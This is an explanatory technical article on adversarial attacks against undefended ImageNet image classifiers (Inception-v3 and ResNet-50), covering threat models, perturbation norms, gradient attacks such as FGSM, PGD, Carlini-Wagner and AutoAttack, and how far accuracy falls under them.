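# Adversarial Vulnerability of Undefended ImageNet Classifiers: Inception-v3 and ResNet-50

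## What are Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and what makes them undefended baselines?

Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 are convolutional neural networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Researchers at Google published Inception-v3 in December 2015, and researchers at Microsoft published ResNet-50 the same month. Both networks classify roughly three in four ordinary photographs correctly, but either can fail on almost all adversarial examples, which are photographs with small, deliberate changes that people often can't notice. A classifier trained only on ordinary images, with no defense against such changes, is called a standard model. It serves as an undefended baseline when researchers compare it with a defended model.

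### ImageNet

The photographs come from ImageNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as over 14 million images, labelled by hand under more than 20,000 categories. In work on these two networks, though, "ImageNet" almost always means a much smaller subset, used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the subset was built. The subset has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and attack experiments normally use all or a sample of the validation images.

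A network outputs a score for each class. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class has the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. Top-5 is more lenient, which is arguably reasonable because many of the 1,000 classes are similar (several are breeds of sled dog). The winning top-5 error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 3.57% in 2015, below the figure of about 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives for a trained human. The 3.57% came from combining the predictions of six residual networks, and ResNet-50 alone has a higher error.

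### The two architectures

A convolutional network slides small grids of learned weights (filters) over the image, and each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. Wider filters cover more of the image at once but require more computation, because a 5×5 filter has 25 weights and a 3×3 filter has only 9.

Inception-v3 descends from GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) introduced the Inception module, which runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. The network is mostly a stack of these modules. In *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) kept the modules but reduced their computation by factorisation, which means replacing a large filter with a sequence of small ones that covers the same area. For example, two 3×3 layers cover a 5×5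 patch with 18 weights instead of 25, a saving of 28%. In the middle of the network, they also used a 1×7 filter followed by a 7×1. The finished network takes images of 299×299 pixels and has fewer than 25 million parameters (learned weights).

ResNet-50 came out of a puzzle. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one, 28.54% against 27.94%. The deeper network did worse on its own training images too, so overfitting could not be the reason. In principle the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged and done no harm, but training did not find that solution. So the team built it in. Each block of layers computes

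y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input, F is whatever the layers inside the block compute, and the "+ x" is a shortcut that carries the input around them. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only has to push F towards zero. With shortcuts the 34-layer error dropped to 25.03%, while the 18-layer error hardly moved. ResNet-50 uses the same trick on blocks of three convolutions: a 1×1 that narrows the data, a 3×3, and a 1×1 that widens it again. It takes images of 224×224 pixels and has about 25.6 million parameters.

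Neither network was trained to resist an attacker. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over ordinary photographs, where the loss is high if the network gives the correct class a low probability. He et al. randomly rescaled, cropped and mirrored the photographs and changed their colours. Szegedy et al. added label smoothing, which takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all 1,000 classes to make the network less confident. This raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. These measures help the networks classify new ordinary photographs, but none of them trains the networks on changes chosen to do the most damage.

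### Pre-trained weights, and which ones

Szegedy and colleagues trained their best Inception models by running 50 copies in parallel, each on its own graphics processor, for 100 passes over the data. Others can skip this work by using a pre-trained network, whose weights have already been trained and published in a file called a checkpoint. Keras, a popular deep-learning library, downloads the file automatically when a user creates the model. TensorFlow includes the same collection of models, and torchvision, the PyTorch project's vision library, also has Inception-v3 and ResNet-50.

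This convenience probably did more than any property of the architectures to make these two the usual models to test. The most direct attacks need the model's weights, and another laboratory needs the same weights to check a result. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a pre-trained Inception v3 on all 50,000 validation images. They gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and justified this mainly on practical grounds, since they could then use one Inception v3 for every experiment without devising and training another model.

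"A pre-trained ResNet-50" is ambiguous because torchvision offers two sets of weights for the model, according to PyTorch's *resnet50* page. V1 was trained with a simple recipe close to the original. V2 was trained with a newer recipe that raised accuracy by over 4.7 points on the same architecture, according to PyTorch's *How to train state of the art models using TorchVision latest primitives*. Inception-v3 varies less, as PyTorch's *inception_v3* page and the converted copy in MMClassification's *Inception V3* listing show.

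| Network | Published by | Checkpoint | Top-1 | Top-5 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Keras | InceptionV3 | 77.9% | 93.7% | 23.9 million |
| Inception-v3 | PyTorch | V1 (the only one) | 77.3% | 93.5% | 27.2 million |
| Inception-v3 | MMClassification | converted weights | 77.6% | 93.6% | 23.8 million |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | ResNet50 | 74.9% | 92.1% | 25.6 million |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | V1 | 76.1% | 92.9% | 25.6 million |
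| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | V2 (default) | 80.9% | 95.4% | 25.6 million |

These are clean accuracies, the share of validation images classified correctly with no attack. The parameter count for torchvision's Inception-v3 looks odd but isn't a problem. Hugging Face's *Model card for inception_v3.tv_in1k* lists the same weights at 23.8 million parameters, and the difference matches the size of an auxiliary classifier, a side branch used only during training.

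Torchvision's ResNet-50 is a variant called ResNet v1.5, which downsamples at a different convolution inside the block than the network in the original paper. NVIDIA's *ResNet50 pretrained weights (PyTorch, AMP, ImageNet)* page reports that v1.5 is about half a point more accurate. The choice of weights is a larger problem for anyone reading old results. Torchvision now loads V2 when a user requests the default or best weights, and PyTorch warns that this choice may change between versions. A paper that specifies only "torchvision ResNet-50" therefore leaves nearly five points of clean accuracy unspecified, and the newer training recipe may also affect vulnerability.

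### The discovery

Researchers discovered the weakness two years before either network existed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value within its permitted range. They found such a change every time, on several networks including AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner. In their AlexNet illustrations, randomly chosen photographs are all classified as "ostrich" after changes averaging about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is under two grey levels out of 255. They named the altered images adversarial examples. A fair share of these also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, so a quirk of one training run is unlikely to explain them. The search was slow, but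 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived a much faster, single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They based it on their hypothesis that adversarial examples result from the networks' largely linear behaviour, and demonstrated it on GoogLeNet, the direct ancestor of Inception-v3.

### The threat model

The 2013 paper looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, while the 2014 paper fixes the size of the change in advance and measures how much damage it does. Most of the figures for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 come from the fixed-size version, and they mean little without the assumptions made about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls these assumptions the threat model and divides them into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

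*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the usual definitions of an attack's goals. Here C(x) is the class the classifier assigns to image x, y is the true class, and x′ is the altered image. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y, so any wrong class will do. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = y*, a class the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which they considered an uninteresting error. For one of their attacks they therefore targeted the class the network rated least likely, which causes errors such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

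NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may be able to send queries and read the replies. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. NIST calls the white-box assumption very strong and justifies it as a test of the worst case. That is right for a company's private model, but when anyone can download a model's checkpoint, the assumption is true of at least the weights.

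The attacker's capabilities need to be specified numerically. Here the attacker may change only the pixels of the test image, not the weights or the training data, and the distance between x and x′ must not exceed a perturbation budget, ε. The reasoning is that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so a new label must be an error. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited model of real threats, since real attackers don't have to keep to a budget. This limitation weakens claims of safety much more than findings of weakness, because a network that fails under these restrictions will also fail when the attacker has more freedom.

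Results obtained under different rules are therefore not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, states that attack success rates in general measure different risks when the threat models or objectives differ.

### Measuring the change

A 224×224 colour image is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Subtract the original list from the altered one and call the differences δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Two measures of their size cover most of the literature:

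- L∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the root of the sum of all the squared changes.

The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same two changes differently. Suppose one change alters a single value by 200 grey levels and another alters every value by 4. The first is fifty times as large under L∞ (200 against 4), but on ResNet-50's input the second is nearly eight times as large under L2 (about 1,550 against 200). The L2 norm of a uniform change also grows with image size. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a uniform change of 4 grey levels has an L2 norm of 6.1 on ResNet-50's input and 8.1 on Inception-v3's, so the same L2 limit is stricter on uniform changes for Inception-v3.

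Units cause more trouble than norms. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most software divides by 255, and torchvision then normalises by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation (0.229 for red, 0.224 for green, 0.225 for blue). The mean cancels when one image is subtracted from another, but dividing by the standard deviation multiplies every difference by more than four.

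| ε in grey levels (0–255) | ε on the 0–1 scale | After normalisation: red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.0078 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.0157 | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.0314 | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.139 |
| 16 | 0.0627 | 0.274 | 0.280 | 0.279 |

If an experimenter intends ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, nearly 8 grey levels, but applies it after normalisation, the attack can change each pixel value by less than 2 grey levels, and the network will seem more robust than it is. The budget in Goodfellow and colleagues' GoogLeNet demonstration is easy to misread for a similar reason. They gave it as 0.007, which looks like 1.8 grey levels, but explain that it was exactly one because GoogLeNet's input range is wider than 0 to 1. From here on, L∞ budgets are in grey levels, so ε = 4 means 4/255 on the 0–1 scale. Kurakin and colleagues stopped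 at ε = 16 in most of their experiments because people see a change of that size as slight noise, if they notice it at all.

### Counting the damage

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack causes an error, usually counting only images that the classifier labeled correctly before the attack. The same experiment yields both figures, and they can differ considerably.

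Take 1,000 images, with invented counts. The classifier gets 760 right before the attack, so clean accuracy is 76%. An untargeted attack then turns 684 of the 760 and fails on the other 76. Robust accuracy is 76 out of 1,000, or 7.6%. Attack success rate is 684 out of 760, or 90%. The 240 images that were wrong from the start count against robust accuracy, since an attacker can leave them alone, but drop out of the success rate altogether. The two figures are tied together:

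robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

In this example, robust accuracy is 0.76 × 0.10 = 0.076. The formula holds only when the attack success rate is calculated over the 760 images classified correctly before the attack, and Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be classified correctly. Someone who counted every wrong label after the attack would report a success rate of 924 out of 1,000, or 92.4%, from the same run. Targeted success rates are even less closely related to robust accuracy. If 608 of the 684 turned images had landed in the class the attacker wanted, targeted success would be 80% of the 760, but robust accuracy would stay at 7.6% because it counts any wrong label as an error.

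The count of 76 survivors is the least certain number in the example, because those images withstood only one attack with one set of settings. Showing that they would withstand every attack within the budget would require finding the worst permitted change for each image, which Carlini and colleagues describe as usually intractable. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, and a better attack can only lower it.

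## How does a gradient attack change the classifier's answer?

Training a network and attacking it use nearly the same calculation. Both start from the loss J(θ, x, y), which depends on the weights θ, the image x and the true class y. For classifiers like Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, this is normally the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true class. The gradient of the loss is a list of the rates at which the loss changes with each weight or pixel value.

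Training adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, while the images stay fixed. A gradient attack instead changes the image, moving each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, and leaves the weights as they are. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, already works backwards from the loss through every layer, so extending it to the pixels takes little extra computation. As the loss rises, p_y falls, and the label changes once another class has a higher probability. The attacker uses the loss because the label stays constant over small changes and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

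### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the gradient at each pixel value, and η₁, η₂ and so on for the changes the attacker makes. For small changes,

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + …

FGSM treats this approximation as exact. Under an L∞ limit the best change is then easy to find, because each pixel value has its own term in the sum and its own limit, and the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. In one line, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues give it,

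x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the pixels and sign turns each number into +1 or −1 (or 0). The predicted rise in the loss is ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + …).

L∞ limits only the largest change to any pixel value, so the best step moves a value that hardly matters as far as the most important one. L2 limits the combined size of all the changes, so a larger change to one value leaves less room for the others. The best step under L2 is therefore proportional to the gradient itself and changes the most important pixel values most.

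A classifier small enough to attack by hand shows the method at work. It has four inputs and computes the score

s = 0.5x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5x₄

and it answers "cat" if s is positive and "dog" if s is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), which really is a cat, scores 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. To raise the loss the attacker has to lower the score, so each input moves against the sign of its weight. With ε = 0.1:

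| Input | Weight | Original value | Change | New value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| x₂ | −1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| x₄ | −0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The effects add up to −0.4, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' sizes (0.5 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 4). The score drops from 0.2 to −0.2, and the answer becomes "dog". Random changes of the same size are much less likely to change the answer. Of the 16 ways to move four inputs up or down by 0.1, only three push this score below zero. The attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has over 150,000.

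FGSM is exact for a linear classifier like this one. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it finds the most damaging change within the limit for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. It has no such guarantee for a deep network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested FGSM's linear approximation on networks made of many linear pieces joined together. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the approximation held. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random direction. So the gradient at the original image can differ greatly from the gradient after a full step of size ε.

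### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new image, and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the basic iterative method (BIM) in their paper on the physical world:

x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Clip pulls each pixel value back if it has moved more than ε from the original or left the range 0 to 255. With ε = 4, a value that starts at 100 must stay between 96 and 104, and one that starts at 253 can rise only to 255.

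Kurakin and colleagues set the step size α to one grey level and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. Above ε = 16, ε + 4 is the smaller term, so ε = 32 takes 36 steps. A pixel value needs at least ε steps to change by the full ε, and the formula adds a few more in case the value reverses direction along the way. They describe the choice as a heuristic that also kept the computation manageable, since each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network.

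On the four-input classifier, ten BIM steps of 0.01 would lead to exactly the same point as one FGSM step of 0.1, because the gradient of a linear score always points the same way. BIM can beat FGSM only where the loss is curved.

BIM always starts from the original image, so it always climbs the same slope and may stop at a point that is only locally the worst. The usual form of projected gradient descent (PGD) starts instead from a random point within the budget and can start again from others. (The name comes from minimising a function. The attacker maximises the loss, but the arithmetic is the same apart from a sign, and "projected" refers to the clipping.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed the attack inside a larger problem:

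min over θ of the average over images of [ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

FGSM, BIM and PGD attack a fixed network by approximating the inner maximum. Adversarial training addresses the outer minimum, adjusting the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change.

A network's loss has many local maxima, so PGD could plausibly fail to solve the inner problem of maximising it. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images. The runs ended far apart from each other, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. This conjecture extrapolates from small images, since they worked with MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten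 classes).

Their settings don't carry over to ImageNet either. On MNIST, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, they took 7 steps of two grey levels with ε = 8, and 20 steps for their hardest test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack, but the name alone doesn't specify the number of steps, their size or the number of starts. Some papers even use it for runs that begin at the original image rather than at a random point.

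### Choosing the wrong class

All of these attacks are untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen class into the loss and moves the pixels so that the loss falls. With Kurakin and colleagues' least likely class, y_LL, as the target, the one-step version is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL))

and the iterative version repeats the step with the same clipping, step size and number of steps as BIM. The minus sign is the only other difference from FGSM.

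In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an Inception-v3 on images made with FGSM, the one-step version of the attack. The network then classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM computes its change from the true label in a simple, predictable way, and they believe the network learned to infer the label from the change. They called this label leaking. The effect disappears with the least-likely-class step, which doesn't use the true label. An ordinary Inception-v3 isn't trained on FGSM images, so it has no chance to learn this.

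### Searching for the smallest change

The attacks so far spend a fixed budget. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead search for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The objective that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out is

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) ≠ C(x)

where r is the change, ‖r‖₂ is its L2 norm and C(x) is the class the network assigns.

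For a linear score with two classes, a formula gives the answer. The boundary between the classes is where the score is zero, and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to it:

r = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

where w is the list of weights. In the cat-and-dog example, s = 0.2 and ‖w‖₂² = 0.25 + 1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.5, so r is about (−0.018, 0.036, −0.073, 0.018), with an L2 norm of 0.085. The FGSM change had an L2 norm of 0.2. If the attacker wants the smallest L∞ change instead, every input moves by 0.2 / 4 = 0.05, so the budget of 0.1 was twice what the attack needed.

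A deep network has curved boundaries and many classes. DeepFool deals with this by repeating three operations until the label changes:

1. Treat every class score as linear around the current image.
2. For each other class k, estimate the distance to the boundary as |f_k − f_c| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_c‖₂, where f_c is the score of the original class and f_k that of class k.
3. Move straight to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.

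DeepFool's search often stops exactly on the decision boundary, so at the end it lengthens the whole change by 2% to push the image across. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that it took about 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet, compared with 0.08 seconds for FGSM. The method is greedy, and they acknowledge that it may miss the smallest change.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is slower and more thorough. In its basic form it is targeted: it looks for the smallest δ that gives the image a chosen class t. "The label must be t" is a hard condition for an optimiser to handle, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

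‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ − Z_t , −κ )

The Zᵢ are the logits, the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, the value they used, the penalty is positive while any other class has a higher logit than t, and zero once t's logit is at least as high as the rest. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's logit is higher by a margin, which produces a more confident mistake.

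They chose this f after trying seven candidates on MNIST. The cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had most often suggested, performed worst, needing changes about three times as large as the best candidate did. Its gradient is about 2⁻²⁰ on average near the original image and about 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the optimiser moves towards the target regardless of how far that is from the original image. Logits change much more evenly during the search.

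Even with a good f, the result depends on c. If c is too small, the image never reaches class t, and if c is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that succeeds. In the MNIST comparison, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. Clipping pixels to the valid range after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, so they wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and optimised v instead.

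*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper for a software library of attacks, gives the untargeted form. It replaces f with max(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ + κ, 0), so any other class can overtake the true class y.

Limiting the L∞ norm takes a further adjustment. If the attacker simply minimises the largest change, the gradient affects only that one pixel value, the next largest change grows to replace it, and the search goes back and forth between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold τ and multiplied τ by 0.9 each time all the changes fell below it. Finally, they rounded pixel values to whole grey levels, because an image file can't store anything finer, and counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. Some of the changes these attacks find are small enough for rounding to undo, which is rarely a problem with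 FGSM. The procedure was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though no image took more than a few minutes.

### AutoAttack

An attacker can take the time to adjust all these settings to suit the network, but someone testing their own defence has less reason to try hard. Many defences that looked strong under PGD later failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to take the choice of settings away from the tester. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, each covering a way that plain PGD can fail.

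| Part | How it searches | Settings | Weakness of plain PGD it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps from one start | A fixed step size that ignores progress |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, towards 9 classes in turn | 100 steps per class | A gradient that vanishes when the network is very confident |
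| Targeted FAB | Smallest change, towards 9 classes in turn | 100 steps per class | Dependence on a step size and on the scale of the scores |
| Square Attack | Random square-shaped changes | 5,000 queries | Dependence on gradients |

**APGD-CE.** Plain PGD uses a fixed step size, which can be too large to avoid overshooting the best points or too small to get near them. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set intervals (after steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and so on in a 100-step run). It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled and the step size wasn't recently halved. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

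**Targeted APGD-DLR.** Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying all of them by 100 leaves every decision the same, but the probability of the first class is now so close to 1 that a computer working in 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking: the network is no more robust, but its gradients have become useless. Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio,

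DLR = −(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. It equals −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for the original logits and −0.5 again for the enlarged ones, because the factor of 100 cancels. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and aims at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

The new loss lowered accuracy more than the new step rule did. Across 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the best PGD variant in the comparison reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss. APGD reduced it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the untargeted DLR loss. On one CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients, APGD-CE left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while targeted APGD-DLR left 41.16%.

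**Targeted FAB**, the third part, comes from an earlier paper by the same pair, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). Like DeepFool, FAB treats the scores as linear and finds the closest point on the estimated boundary. Nothing in DeepFool keeps the result near the original image, so FAB also finds the point on the same boundary closest to the original, and moves to a weighted average of the two points. Whenever it crosses into another class, it goes 10% of the way back towards the original and continues, so it follows the boundary while getting closer to the original. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. The targeted version is meant for datasets like ImageNet, where the untargeted one would need gradients for all 1,000 classes at every step.

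*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't obstruct it. The method changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the network closer to a mistake, and tries another square.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The combined accuracy can therefore be lower than under any single attack, as it was for one CIFAR-10 defence in the 2020 tests. The defence had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, which FAB did not reduce. APGD-CE lowered it to 39.99%, targeted APGD-DLR to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. Together the attacks left 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images. The paper that proposed the defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

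Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Most of its components are meant to deal with defences. A standard Inception-v3 or ResNet-50 has no defence, and simple iterative attacks already cause most of the loss in accuracy.

### Two kinds of stronger attack

"A stronger attack" can mean a larger budget or a better search within the same budget, and either can lower accuracy.

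Every change allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 8, so an attacker who always found the worst permitted change would do at least as well with the larger ε. Real attacks don't always find that change, so they can do worse as ε grows. FGSM, for example, always moves each pixel value by the full ε, and when ε is large it may step past a point that would have fooled the network. Kurakin and colleagues measured slightly higher accuracy on a standard Inception-v3 at ε = 16 than at ε = 8 under the one-step least-likely-class attack. The network can't have become more robust, so the attack must have used the larger ε less effectively.

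A better search for adversarial examples lowers a network's measured accuracy even when the network and ε stay the same, so weaker attacks overstate its robustness. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained MNIST network against several attacks at ε = 0.3. It classified 95.6% of images correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier at ε = 4 from the 33.38% reported in the original paper to 27.6%.

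The number of steps is a poor measure of how good a search is, because many badly chosen steps can be weaker than fewer good ones. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, and that extremely small steps didn't give better results.

DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and FAB have no budget to enlarge, so only a better search, which finds smaller changes, can make them stronger. One run also gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every ε, provided the attack minimised the norm used to measure ε. This estimate is the share of all test images that the network first classified correctly and for which the smallest change found is larger than ε.

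## How far does accuracy fall as the attack grows stronger?

A standard Inception-v3 classifies about 78% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. When no pixel value can change by more than 16 grey levels, its accuracy falls to nearly 30% under a weaker attack and below 1% under a strong one. Kurakin and colleagues measured both accuracies under attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, using a standard network they trained to compare with their adversarially trained one.

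### Inception-v3 at four budgets

They attacked all 50,000 validation images with ε between 2 and 16. The table gives the standard network's clean and robust accuracy.

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One-step least-likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative (BIM) | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
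| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM row comes from a separate comparison, in which the network had trained for 90,000 steps instead of 140,000 or more. That is probably why the clean accuracy in that row is lower.

The choice of attack affects accuracy more here than the perturbation budget ε does. Raising ε from 4 to 16 under the basic iterative attack lowers the network's accuracy by 2.2 points. Switching to an attack that targets the least likely class, at ε = 16, lowers it by another 25 points.

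Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, the network still correctly classifies about 11,650 of the 50,000 images (23.3%) at ε = 2, 2,750 at ε = 4, 900 at ε = 8 and 350 at ε = 16. Part of this fall probably comes from the longer search, because under the team's rule for the number of steps, the attack takes only two or three steps at ε = 2 but 20 at ε = 16. The 23.3% at ε = 2 in particular probably overstates the network's robustness.

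Under the one-step attacks, most of the drop in accuracy occurs by ε = 2, and larger budgets change it little. Accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack rises from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. With 50,000 images the margin of error is about 0.4 points, so the rise isn't chance. It also recurs in the team's other runs. Another standard Inception-v3 scored 31.5%, 27.7%, 27.8% and 29.7% at the four budgets, and a deeper version with two extra Inception modules scored 33.5%, 30.0%, 30.0% and 31.6%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) used the same one-step attack on an Inception-v3 from TensorFlow's public collection. With a budget of 16/256, accuracy on 10,000 images was 30.4% (reported as a 69.6% error rate).

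### Why one large step stops helping

In "Adversarial Examples in the Physical World", Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on a pre-trained Inception-v3 with ε from 2 to 128. At ε = 2, the attack halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed roughly level until ε = 32, before declining slowly to almost zero at ε = 128.

The late decline says little about adversarial examples, because at the largest budgets people can't recognise the content either.

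The flat stretch needs a different explanation. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked Inception-v3 with ε from 1 to 40 and found that FGSM's success rate fell when ε was large. They attribute this largely to the linear approximation, which is no longer appropriate far from the original image.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose that, along the direction FGSM chooses, the loss rises by

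ε − ε²/8

The slope of the loss is 1 at the original image, so FGSM's approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 2 at ε = 2, 4 at ε = 4 and 8 at ε = 8. The actual rises are 1.5, 2 and 0. The step of 8 goes past the peak at 4 and brings the loss back to its starting value, so the model may well classify the image correctly again. An attack that moves one grey level at a time, measuring the slope at each step, would reach a slope of zero at 4 and could stay there or turn in another direction.

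The values of ε at which FGSM causes a misclassification differ from image to image. As ε grows, the attack begins to succeed on some images and overshoots on others, which the model then classifies correctly again. If the two groups are about the same size, total accuracy hardly changes.

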